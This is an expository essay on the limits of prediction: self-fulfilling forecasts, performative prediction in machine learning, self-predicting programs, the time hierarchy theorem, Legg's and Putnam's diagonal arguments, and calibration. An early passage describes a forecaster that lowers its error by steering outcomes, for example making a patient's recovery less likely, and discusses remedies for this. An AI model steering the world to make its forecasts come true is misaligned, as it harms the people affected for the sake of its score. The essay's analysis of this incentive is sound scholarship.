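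*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do, like bank customers who withdraw their money because they expect others to. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy. In Palacio-Vera's model, a private forecast is one that has no effect on events. If a group contains enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not, because people's belief makes it true. The forecaster then needs credibility more than knowledge. If a newspaper causes a bank run by predicting one, its forecast is true, but this is little evidence that it understands the customers beyond their trust in newspapers.

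A rule that rewards accuracy doesn't remove this influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce a forecaster's errors: learning, which fits the forecasts to the world as it is, and steering, which changes the world to make it easier to forecast. Perdomo's event with the jump at 50 per cent shows how much the two can differ. Forecasts close to 50 per cent are almost exactly right about the probability, but their average squared error is about 0.25, because the event either happens or doesn't. A forecast of 0 makes the probability 1 per cent and cuts the average squared error to 0.01. A forecast of 1 does equally well. If the event is a patient's recovery, a forecaster who cares only about squared error has no reason to prefer a forecast of 1 to a forecast of 0.

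One remedy is to ask what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, an online forum post, proposes this for a powerful forecasting program. Users could then ask separately what would follow from each action they are considering. Assuming that the forecast is ignored removes the program's incentive to look for a self-fulfilling prophecy. It also makes the forecast harder to check, because if people do act on it, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

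### Finding the fixed point

Making a correct public forecast is harder than Grunberg and Modigliani suggested when they concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are "those of private predictions". A private forecast requires the pollster to know how people will vote, but calculating a fixed point requires knowing how they would vote after each forecast that might appear. Palacio-Vera points out that this includes how far they would believe it. If the pollster thinks voters react half as strongly as they really do, and so uses 0.62 − 0.1p, the pollster publishes 0.564 and the candidate gets 0.507.

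Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, took up Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on only a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster who gets several attempts can start without knowing the reaction. In the election example, the pollster can publish each result as the next forecast:

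| Published share | Resulting share |
|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 0.500 | 0.520 |
| 0.520 | 0.516 |
| 0.516 | 0.5168 |

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by −0.2, so the forecasts alternate between the two sides of it and get closer each time. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that for straight-line reactions like this one, the method converges only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1.

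Hardt also gives a shortcut that lets the pollster calculate the fixed point after two rounds and publish it. When the pollster lowered the forecast by 0.10, the result rose by 0.02, so the multiplier must be −0.2 and the constant must be 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.62. The shortcut works even if the multiplier is too large for the forecasts to converge, but voters have to react the same way both times. If opinion drifts between the polls for other reasons, the pollster can't separate the drift from the reaction.

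#### Retraining a model

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt extended this procedure to machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A forecast is "performative" if it influences what it predicts. A company trains a model, uses it to make predictions about many people, collects data on how they behave, and trains a new model on that data. A model is stable if training on the data it produces yields the same model. Stability is a weaker condition than correctness, because a stable model only has to be the best available for that data.

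The paper proves that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ρ = εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, and β measures how much a shift in the data changes the slope of the error that training minimizes. γ measures how sharply that error curves upwards around the best model. After each round of retraining, the distance to the stable model is at most ρ times what it was before. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged, which is impossible. In the election example, with squared error, ρ is 0.2. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's conditions fails.

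A similar threshold applies when several forecasters retrain at once and affect one another's data. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) shows that if their combined influence is below 1 on a suitable measure, they approach the same stable set of models from any starting point.

The bank is above the threshold. Near the fixed point at one half, each round multiplies the distance from that point by about 1.5. A first forecast of 0.6 leads to 0.648, then to 0.716, and eventually all the customers withdraw their money. A first forecast of 0.4 leads to 0.352, then to 0.284, and eventually none of them do. So a newspaper that only repeats last week's figure as this week's forecast still determines which outcome occurs by choosing the first forecast.

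Forecasts can also converge without being right. Suppose people watch a video for 2 + 1.5p minutes when a platform predicts p minutes, because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. If the platform keeps retraining on the resulting watch times, its predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that penalising large predictions can stop this. With a penalty that divides each new prediction by four, the predictions converge to 0.8 minutes, although people then watch for 3.2. If the platform applies this penalty to many videos that respond equally strongly to promotion, its predictions will be too low but will still rank the videos correctly.

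#### Fixed points that are hard to find or missing

A pollster who forecasts a single number can find a fixed point of any continuous reaction by trial and error. If the result is higher than the forecast, a fixed point lies above the forecast, and if it is lower, one lies below. Each trial halves the range to search, so ten trials narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size.

Stable models are much harder to find when they have many parameters. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that when ρ is only slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. There is probably no efficient way to find such a stable model, so a stable forecast may exist that no predictor is fast enough to find.

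If the reaction to a forecast jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no forecast that comes true. *Performative Prediction* gives the example of an outcome that is 1 when the forecast is one half or less and 0 when it is higher. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the forecaster choose at random from several models. In the jump example, suppose the forecaster starts at 1/2 and then always forecasts the average of all past outcomes. The forecasts are 1/2, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, gradually settling near 1/2. A forecaster who picks at random from a long run of these forecasts does almost as well as the best single forecast would have done on the same outcomes. They prove that many standard learning methods give this kind of stability however people react.

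The original method could require a very large number of models, but a big social media platform may be able to introduce only a few dozen new ones a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that needs far fewer. Making the tolerated error ten times smaller adds a roughly fixed number of models, whereas with the original method it multiplied the number required. Under the conditions of the 2020 theorem, if ρ is at most 1, the forecaster can average the models' parameters to get a single stable model and stop randomising.

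Forecasts can be stable in this sense without being close to the individual outcomes. In the jump example, the forecasts settle near one half, but every outcome is 0 or 1.

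## A computer asked to predict itself

A pollster can finish a forecast before the voters react to it, but when a computer forecasts its own output, making the forecast is part of the behaviour it has to forecast. Karl Popper argued in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) that no machine can predict itself completely, even in a world that obeys Newton's laws.

Popper wanted to refute the doctrine that science could in principle predict any event to any desired precision. According to Takács, Popper required the predictor to know every law of physics, to be able to do any relevant calculation, and to be a physical part of the system it predicts. Such a predictor would have to forecast itself too. If it can't, the doctrine is false even without quantum mechanics.

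### Popper's arguments

In one argument, a machine has to write down its complete present state before it can calculate its next one. Writing the description changes the machine, because it adds marks to the tape. The description is incomplete until the machine adds an account of these marks, and that account needs describing too. Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, has a similar problem. After a year of writing his autobiography, he has only covered the first day of his life.

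Popper also uses Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of axioms cannot prove its own consistency if it includes ordinary arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs. He treats all the information a computer holds at some later time as a system of this kind, so the computer could not settle at that time whether its information is consistent. Popper suggests that the computer also can't predict beforehand whether it will be able to answer this question, because the question is undecidable.

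The remaining argument is that information changes the machine that receives it. Once a machine has information about its own state, that information is part of its state, so it describes the machine as it was before the information arrived. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect". Stenner (1963), in *Paradox, Prediction and Self-Vitiating Hypotheses*, takes a mechanical example from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. A radar locates an aircraft, a computer works out where to point a gun, and a motor turns the barrel. The calculation is correct, but the signals that carry it to the motor also disturb the motor, and the shot misses.

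Rummens and Cuypers find these arguments interesting but not fully convincing, and think Popper seems to admit as much near the end of his paper. They think the arguments about description and self-information concern only how much a finite machine can store and find out, and they want a limit that holds even without such restrictions. They answer the Gödel argument with an improved computer that responds to every mathematical question with an error message, and can therefore correctly predict that it will respond to Popper's question the same way.

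The Gödel argument is hard to apply even to a computer that tries to answer. By noon the computer will either have printed an answer or not, and anyone who started an identical computer an hour earlier would know which in advance. Gödel's theorem is about what a system can ever prove, but running a machine until noon is enough to find out what it prints by then.

#### Predicting future knowledge

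Popper applied the same idea to whole societies in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which argues against the view that history follows laws that let us predict its course. As McDonough (2021) explains in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can scientifically predict the growth of scientific knowledge, so nobody can predict the course of history. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to cause mass starvation but could not have known what people would later learn about producing food.

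Popper conceded that his 1957 book did not prove the step about scientific knowledge, and said that a proof existed elsewhere. The proof eventually appeared in *The Open Universe* (1982), a different work from Ismael's. According to Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history*, it is supposed to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Popper's summary in the 1957 book adds that a predictor who tries will get the result only after the event, too late to count as a prediction.

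Stenner objects that Popper's claim that "we cannot anticipate to-day what we shall know only tomorrow" is close to a tautology. A being that had studied a thousand civilisations on other planets might be able to predict when humans would learn to split the atom. This does not answer Popper, because the being is an outsider and Popper was asking whether a society can predict itself.

Stenner's better reply is that a forecast can name a discovery without making it. Suppose somebody predicts that a child will first know a certain law of biology at twenty-one. If the child overhears this and repeats the law, the prediction isn't necessarily wrong, because the child still has no evidence for the law and may not understand it. Similarly, a laboratory can predict that it will have sequenced a genome by June without knowing the sequence, which would be much harder to predict.

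### A program that contains its own text

The argument about description suggests that a machine is always too small to hold a full description of itself. The biologist John Maynard Smith made a similar point about Laplace's intelligence when reviewing Popper's 1982 book: no calculator smaller than the universe could contain the information it would need. But a program can contain a complete description of itself. The trick also works in English:

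> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will print exactly the instruction. The same thing in Python, a common programming language, takes two lines:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap marked %r. The second line prints the template with a quoted copy of the template in the gap. This avoids the regress of descriptions of descriptions because the program uses the same text both as a pattern to follow and as material to copy.

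Kleene proved in his 1938 recursion theorem that for any procedure a computer can carry out on a program's text, there is a program that carries out that procedure on its own text. So a program can count its own characters, search itself for mistakes, or run a simulation of itself. A programmer therefore can't prevent self-reference by keeping a program's text out of its input.

Maynard Smith's objection still applies to some machines. A memory of ten bits can be in 1,024 states, but nine of those bits can only distinguish 512. So no machine can reserve part of its memory for an exact record of whatever state the whole memory is in. If the universe began in a state with no pattern, nothing inside it could store that state in full. But if a computer starts with an empty memory, its program's text and the number of steps it has taken determine everything in its memory afterwards, so it can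 store the text and work out the rest when needed.

### Self-predictions that succeed

A program that prints "I will print 0" and then prints 0 has predicted itself correctly. This case is trivial, but it shows that self-prediction is sometimes possible. A program can also make a correct forecast by examining itself. For example, it can count the characters in its own source code, print "I will print 1" if the count is even or "I will print 0" if it is odd, and then print that digit.

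Takács criticises Rummens and Cuypers for considering only predictors that are separate from their targets, and argues that a physical predictor can never know in advance what it will itself compute. These small programs are counterexamples. Takács reasons that the predictor could choose to do the opposite of its forecast, but a program with no instruction to do so will not.

Suppose a programmer tells a program to find out what it will print by simulating itself from the beginning, and then to print something else. The program never prints anything, so no contradiction arises. The simulated program also begins by simulating itself, as does the program inside that simulation, and so on, so none of them ever reaches the instruction to print.

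### A forecast that arrives too late

Popper later suggested a more serious obstacle, that a self-prediction comes only after the event. Suppose a program needs two steps to simulate each of its own steps, and at step 0 it starts trying to predict what it will do at step 1,000. When it gets to step 1,000, its simulation has only reached step 500. The simulated program has reached step 250 of its own simulation, and the program inside that one has reached step 125. The forecast for step 1,000 arrives at step 2,000.

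If simulating each step takes c steps, the forecast for step T arrives at step cT, which is earlier than T only if c is less than 1. A step-by-step simulator normally needs more than one step for each step it simulates, since it has to look up the instruction, work out its effect and record the result. Syrakos gives the example of a single protein molecule, for which simulating a few microseconds can take many days. Scientists still learn from such simulations, but they cannot use them to forecast what that protein will do next.

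#### The time hierarchy theorem

A cleverer program might skip most of the steps. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, implies that no method of skipping steps works for every program. In plain terms, it shows that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. For example, there are yes-or-no questions about a text of n characters that a program can always answer in about n³ steps, but that no program can always answer in about n² steps. For Turing machines with several tapes, and time limits f(n) and g(n) that are themselves easy to compute, g(n) steps are enough to solve some problem that f(n) steps are not, provided that

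f(n) log f(n) / g(n) → 0 as n grows.

The proof is a diagonal argument with a time limit. A program D reads the text of any program p, runs p on that text for a limited time, and gives the opposite of p's answer. If p has not answered when the time is up, D answers "no". Simulating p takes more steps than running it directly, so D needs somewhat more than f(n) steps. Suppose some program d always gave the same answers as D within f(n) steps. When D reads the text of d, it runs d to the end and gives the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption that they always agree. If the text of d is short, D might run out of time before d finishes, but lengthening d with enough meaningless characters gives D the time it needs.

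The same reasoning applies to prediction. Suppose a program H forecasts, for every program, whether it will answer "yes" within a million steps, and never takes more than 900,000 steps to do so. A programmer can write a program q that runs H on q's own text and then answers the opposite of what H forecasts. If the rest of q's work takes fewer than 100,000 steps, q answers in time and H is wrong about q.

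A slower H can avoid this mistake. If H takes 1,100,000 steps to forecast q, then q runs out of time before it receives the forecast. H can correctly predict that q will not answer "yes" within a million steps, but a copy of q started at the same time as H will have used up those steps before H outputs its prediction.

Seth Lloyd (2012), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies results from computer science to decisions. Lloyd's "deciders" are people or computers that take in a problem and answer yes or no. The halting problem implies that no general method can tell whether every decider will reach a decision. For deciders that have a deadline, Lloyd uses the time hierarchy theorem to conclude that no general method can always predict a decider's answer sooner than the decider reaches it. So deciders may have to work through a decision to find out what they will do, even if the process is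 completely deterministic.

Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free. The test in the title has four questions: Are you a decider? Do you use recursive reasoning (reasoning that can refer to itself)? Can you at least partly simulate yourself and other deciders? Can you predict your own decisions beforehand? He thinks anyone who answers yes to the first three and no to the last will tend to believe they have free will. This is a conjecture about psychology, because the theorem does not establish why people feel free.

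#### Steps and seconds

These results are stated in steps, and an outside predictor with a faster machine can take more steps per second. A computer ten times as fast could run a copy of q and produce the answer well before q does. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, notes that a system may be unpredictable to one observer and perfectly predictable to another. But a faster processor does not help a computer simulate itself ahead of time, because it speeds up the target by the same amount. Other limits do not depend on speed, including some that the physicist David Wolpert proved for devices that forecast one another.

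A predictor might at least hope to know how far ahead it can see. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that in general it can't know this either. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is e, the largest acceptable error is δ, and λ measures how fast errors grow, then forecasts are usable for about

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/e).

If δ is a thousand times e and λ is 0.5 per day, T is about 14 days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately adds only another 14 days. Ganguly claims that working out T for arbitrary systems would require a solution to the halting problem. The paper sketches this connection but doesn't construct the system that would prove it. Even if the claim is true, it only rules out a single method that works for all chaotic systems. Meteorologists know roughly how far ahead they can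 forecast, which Syrakos puts at about two weeks.

### When there is a shortcut

Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, one at a time. It can first use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to calculate that the total will be 500,000,500,000, and then spend a million steps confirming it. The program can predict its own result early because the problem's structure makes most of the steps unnecessary. A program that has entered a repeating cycle can also predict its state a billion steps later by dividing a billion by the length of the cycle and using the remainder.

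In other cases the program settles on its output early. If it chooses a number at 11.50 and prints it at noon, it can announce the number at 11.51. Similarly, Clark's *Prediction Paradox* describes someone who predicts a holiday in Venice because they have already decided to go. A program can also make a less specific forecast. For instance, it may be able to prove from its own code that it will print a whole number from 1 to 6 before it has computed which one.

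Whether a program can predict its own answer early can depend on what information it has. To build a "time-lock puzzle", a cryptographer multiplies two large prime numbers and asks for the result of squaring a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product each time. Someone who knows the primes can get the answer in far fewer steps, but nobody has found a way for anyone else to avoid doing the squarings one after another. A program that does this calculation can therefore predict its own answer early if its code includes the primes, but as far as anyone knows, it can't do so without them.

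The time hierarchy theorem limits only general methods, so we can't use it to tell which of these situations a particular program is in. The program q defeats H, but a different predictor could store the correct forecast for q in a table and produce it immediately. Showing that a particular program has no shortcut requires a separate proof about that program, and such proofs are rare. Lloyd's result therefore doesn't rule out that people can know some of their own decisions in advance, such as what they will have for breakfast.

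### A forecast that nobody has to believe

The neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that an agent's choice remains open to the agent even if physics determines it and somebody else can calculate it in advance. In a 1967 lecture, described by Takács, MacKay supposed that the brain is as mechanical as clockwork and that a computer observes it without disturbing it and predicts what it will do. If the agent then learns of the prediction, its brain changes, since on a mechanistic theory every new belief is a physical change, and the prediction was for the brain as it was before that change.

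Suppose Peter normally takes the bus to work. If he came to believe he would take it today, he would be annoyed at his own laziness and walk. He would also walk if he came to believe he would walk.

| Forecast | If Peter believes it | If Peter does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| "Peter will take the bus" | False, because he walks | True |
| "Peter will walk" | True | False, because he takes the bus |

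The computer can take Peter's reaction into account and offer him the second forecast, which is a fixed point. He would be right to believe it, because it would then be true, but he would also be right not to believe it, because it would then be false. MacKay concluded that no forecast of an agent's choice is one the agent would be correct to accept and mistaken to reject. He called the choice "logically indeterminate" for the agent until the agent makes it, and thought this left room for freedom in a deterministic world.

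The main reply is that the computer's first forecast is true if nobody tells Peter about it. He takes the bus, as predicted, and physical causes determined that he would. He could not have correctly believed this beforehand, but that doesn't make it less true or determined. "Anna is fast asleep" can be true even though Anna could never learn it without making it false, yet nobody concludes that it is indeterminate whether she is asleep. Rummens and Cuypers think that critics in the early 1970s, including the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, showed that MacKay's defence of freedom fails. They also reject the assumption, which MacKay shared with most others in the debate, that free actions must be unpredictable. If someone predicts that you will help a neighbour repair a shed, and you see no reason not to, the prediction doesn't make your help less free.

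MacKay's argument also depends on what the forecast is about. A complete description of Peter's brain has to include his beliefs, so it changes if he comes to believe it, but his choice of transport may not. If Peter has a broken leg and will take the bus whatever he believes, he would be mistaken to reject the forecast "Peter will take the bus."

Takács extends MacKay's case by having Peter monitor his own brain and read the forecast off a screen. The laws of nature and a description of his brain imply a forecast P. Takács argues that reading P adds new information, so a different forecast P′ becomes correct, and Peter "will never be able to get ahead of the process". But if the original description included the screen and Peter's reading of it, it already implied what he would do afterwards, so reading P adds no new information. The computer has to find a forecast to display that will still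 be true after Peter reads it. For example, if Peter has a broken leg, he can read "bus" on the screen and still catch the bus.

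## A predictor tested on sequences as complex as itself

The time hierarchy theorem is about speed, but a similar limit applies to program length, even for predictors with unlimited time and memory. Shane Legg proved it for a simple task in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). In this task, a predictor reads the first n symbols of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next one. The predictor is a program that always gives an answer, and the sequence can be any that a program can generate.

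A predictor "learns" a sequence x₁x₂x₃… if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. In symbols, there is some number m such that

p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m.

This is a very low standard, because the predictor can make a billion mistakes and nobody has to know when it has made its last one.

The program that generates the target isn't given the forecasts, but it can contain a copy of the predictor and use it to compute each one, as Scriven's chooser does.

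### A sequence for every predictor

For any predictor p, Legg builds a sequence that p always gets wrong. The first symbol is the opposite of what p predicts before it has seen anything. The second is the opposite of what p predicts after seeing the first, and so on:

xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁…xₙ).

A program can generate this sequence by running p on the symbols so far and writing down the other symbol. It consists of p and a short piece of extra code, whose length c is the same for every predictor. If K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, then

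K(x) ≤ K(p) + c.

For example, suppose a predictor starts with 0 and after that always repeats the last symbol it saw.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 101010…, which seems easy to predict. Another trivial predictor, which starts with 1 and then always predicts the opposite of the last symbol, gets every symbol right. This second predictor is wrong at every step on 0000…, which the first predictor gets entirely right.

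### How long a general predictor has to be

Since no predictor learns every computable sequence, a more modest aim is to learn all the simple ones. Suppose p learns every sequence whose complexity is at most n bits. It doesn't learn the sequence x that always does the opposite of its forecasts, so the complexity of x must be more than n. Therefore

n < K(x) ≤ K(p) + c, which gives K(p) > n − c.

If the extra code takes 200 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of up to 10,000 bits must be more than 9,800 bits long. Unlimited data and computing time would not make a shorter one possible.

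Legg also describes a predictor that comes close to this minimum. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that produce symbols forever, rather than stopping or getting stuck. The predictor stores h in its code. After seeing k symbols, it runs all the programs of at most n bits side by side until h of them have each produced k + 1 symbols. It picks one whose first k symbols match the data and predicts that program's next symbol. Early on, it may pick a program that will soon get stuck. Once k is large enough, only the h endless programs produce k + 1 symbols, and those that generate some other sequence no longer match the data.

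There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of at most n bits, so storing h takes about n + 1 bits, plus about 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where the number ends. For n = 10,000 this comes to about 10,028 bits, plus a constant for the rest of the code. Nearly all of the predictor's length is therefore h, which it needs to determine when to stop waiting for silent programs. No short program can calculate h for large n, because such a program would give a short predictor of the kind Legg's theorem rules out.

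These predictors exist, but beyond a certain complexity, mathematicians can't prove that any particular program is one. Suppose a consistent system of axioms proved that some program p learns every sequence of complexity up to a very large n. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one like this, and output p. The search program only has to contain the axioms and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. But p has no description much shorter than n bits, so no such proof can exist. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, the barrier appears when n is around 1,000.

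### Simple predictors and complex sequences

Legg's limit applies to predictors that have to learn every sequence up to some complexity. A single sequence can be far more complex than a predictor that learns it. If a sequence starts with the results of a million coin tosses and continues with 0s forever, its complexity is almost certainly close to a million bits. A predictor that always predicts 0 will be wrong about half a million times and then always right. A slightly longer program can learn any sequence that repeats a fixed block, however long and irregular the block is.

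A predictor can forecast a particular target of equal complexity. If an n-bit program generates a sequence, a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can contain that program and run it to get the next symbol. The limit applies to whole classes of targets, even though each target in the class has some predictor that predicts it correctly.

A single sequence can defeat many predictors at once. For every n, Legg constructs a sequence with a complexity of about n bits that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. A larger program runs all the predictors shorter than n bits, counts their mistakes, and copies the forecast of whichever has made the fewest so far. Each term of the sequence is the opposite of what this program forecasts, so at every step a predictor with the fewest mistakes makes another one. Since there are only finitely many of these predictors, all of them go on making mistakes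 forever. This is consistent with Lewis and Richardson's denial that one chooser could defeat every possible predictor, because a predictor of slightly more than n bits can learn the sequence.

### Predictors with limited time

Sequences that only long predictors can learn are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program can produce within 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one that matches the data to predict the next symbol. This can take about four trillion steps after 20 symbols and more than 10⁶⁰ after 100. Real predictors are therefore likely to run into limits on computing time long before program length becomes an obstacle.

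The opposite-sequence argument works for time as well, as Legg notes, because reversing one symbol takes hardly any time.

A predictor with limited time can be judged by whether it does about as well as any other predictor under the same limit. Computer scientists usually ignore constant multipliers when they state time limits, so 3 × 2ⁿ steps and 4 × 2ⁿ steps belong to the same class. A class defined this way may have no best predictor.

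Suppose the nth symbol of a sequence looks like a coin toss to any predictor that can't finish a calculation of g(n) × 2ⁿ steps, where g(n) is the number of times n can be halved before it becomes odd. For example, g(6) = 1 and g(16) = 4. A predictor with 3 × 2ⁿ steps for place n has to guess at every multiple of 16, while one with 4 × 2ⁿ steps has to guess only at multiples of 32. The first 320 places include ten multiples of 16 that aren't multiples of 32. The predictor with 4 × 2ⁿ steps gets all ten right, while the one with 3 × 2ⁿ steps has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. The ratio between their chances grows without limit as the sequence gets longer. A predictor with 5 × 2ⁿ steps would do better than both.

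This argument assumes that some sequences are random enough to defeat any predictor with too little time. It also leaves open whether a predictor from a higher class, whose time limit grows faster than 2ⁿ, could do about as well as every predictor in this class.

### Putnam and Solomonoff

Philosophers met the same obstacle much earlier. Rudolf Carnap had tried to define the degree to which any body of evidence confirms any hypothesis. Hilary Putnam argued in *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1963) that no definition of this kind could be adequate. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, restates the argument as a conflict between two conditions on a method of prediction:

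1. If the data follow a computable pattern, the method eventually gives each next symbol in the pattern a probability above one half, and goes on doing so.
2. The method is itself computable.

If a method meets the second condition, a program can calculate the probability the method gives to the next symbol being 1. The program writes 0 if this probability is above one half and 1 otherwise. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half, so it fails the first condition.

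Putnam wanted a method to detect patterns such as a law that holds at exactly the prime-numbered positions in a series. He argued that existing scientific methods could establish even that law, so any adequate account of those methods had to allow for it. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law.

Putnam also thought that scientists escape the argument, because they choose among hypotheses that people happen to propose. If somebody proposes the true hypothesis, scientists who always use the first one in line that fits the data will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg objects that no program can produce a list of exactly the computable hypotheses, so the scientists rely on outside help that a program could not supply. Carnap's method would do just as well with the same help.

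In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that meets the first condition but not the second. In a simple form described in *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), it gives every computable hypothesis some weight and averages their forecasts, with more weight on hypotheses that have done well. If hypothesis i starts with weight wᵢ and gives the data x a probability of μᵢ(x), the predictor gives the data a probability of

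ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

This sum can't be smaller than any one of its terms. Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of 1/1,024 and gives the actual sequence a probability of 1. The predictor's probability for the sequence then never falls below 1/1,024, however long the sequence gets. That probability at least halves each time the predictor gives the actual next symbol a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most ten times.

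We can still define the sequence that always does the opposite of what Solomonoff's predictor forecasts. But no program can compute those forecasts, so no program can generate this sequence, and it isn't one of the predictor's targets. The predictor succeeds because it is at a higher level than all its targets, where a system's level is the class of problems it can compute.

Leonid Levin put Solomonoff's ideas into a rigorous form that seems closer to usable. A program can estimate the probability of any finite sequence, and its estimates never fall as they approach the right value. But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and estimates of a ratio can go up and down. Sterkenburg points out that anyone using the forecasts has to stop calculating at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

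Some researchers treat Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal for real learning programs to approximate. Sterkenburg argues that this goal rules out almost nothing, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of programming language and time limit. The approximation also loses the ability to learn every computable sequence, which was the reason for wanting the ideal.

### Predictors that randomise

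A predictor can pick its answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbols so far. Legg points out that a program can still generate a contrarian sequence by simulating this predictor to estimate the probabilities, then outputting whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to name. The predictor's chance of being right is then never noticeably better than a fair coin's, which is one half.

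A predictor that announces probabilities instead of symbols needs a different standard of success, usually calibration. For example, it should rain on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, Dawid (1985) used a strict version of this test, in which he also checked calibration on selected days, such as every second day. Any two sequences of forecasts that pass this test must agree in the long run.

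No rule that fixes a single forecast for each day can be calibrated on every sequence. Oakes (1985) proves this in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* by letting the chance of rain depend on the forecast, so that after a forecast of 70 per cent it rains with probability 30 per cent. Dawid gave a simpler example, in which it rains if and only if the forecast is below 50 per cent, so no forecast matches how often it rains afterwards. He concluded that there is "no universal algorithm" for induction.

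Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* argues that these failures are not rare. If two people take turns adding symbols to a sequence, as many as they like each time, one of them can always ruin a given forecaster's calibration, whatever the other adds. Yet a forecaster that starts by assigning probabilities to the possible sequences, and updates them by the rules of probability, is certain in advance that its forecasts will be calibrated.

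#### Calibration by chance

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence by drawing each forecast at random. If the forecaster is about to announce either 40 or 50 per cent, an opponent who controls the weather has to decide whether it will rain without knowing which. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe an opponent who sees everything the forecaster does except the random draw.

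The proof in Foster and Vohra's *Calibration* (2011) treats this as a game in which the forecaster loses whatever the opponent gains. The allowed forecasts are 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. Suppose the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, including the probabilities of any random choices but not their results. It can then calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed forecast, which keeps the calibration error small over a long enough period. The minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can guarantee an equally good average result without knowing the opponent's strategy if it randomises its forecasts. Hart (2022) shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N, so a thousand days are enough for an error of a tenth and a million for a hundredth.

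The method works only if the forecast stays secret until the opponent has chosen the weather. Belot notes that randomising makes no difference if the opponent can respond to the probability the forecaster actually announces. Scriven's chooser could work out a secret forecast from the predictor's information, but nobody can work out the result of a random draw before it happens.

#### What calibration leaves out

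A calibrated forecast can be almost useless. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, use a standard formula that splits a forecaster's average squared error into two parts:

squared error = calibration error + refinement error.

The refinement error measures how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. Suppose dry and rainy days alternate forever, and three forecasters each use a different rule:

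| Forecasts | Calibration error | Refinement error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0% and 100% in turn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% and 90% in turn | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The third forecaster is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful to someone planning a picnic than the first, which is perfectly calibrated but has missed the pattern. Foster and Vohra's method guarantees only that the calibration error becomes small.

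Legg's argument shows that a forecaster with this guarantee may be perfectly calibrated yet do no better than someone who always says 50 per cent. If the forecaster randomises by a computable rule, a program can calculate the average of the forecasts that might come up each day, and make it rain only when this average is below one half. The average is then never closer to the outcome than one half is, so the expected squared error is at least 0.25, which is the error from always saying 50 per cent.

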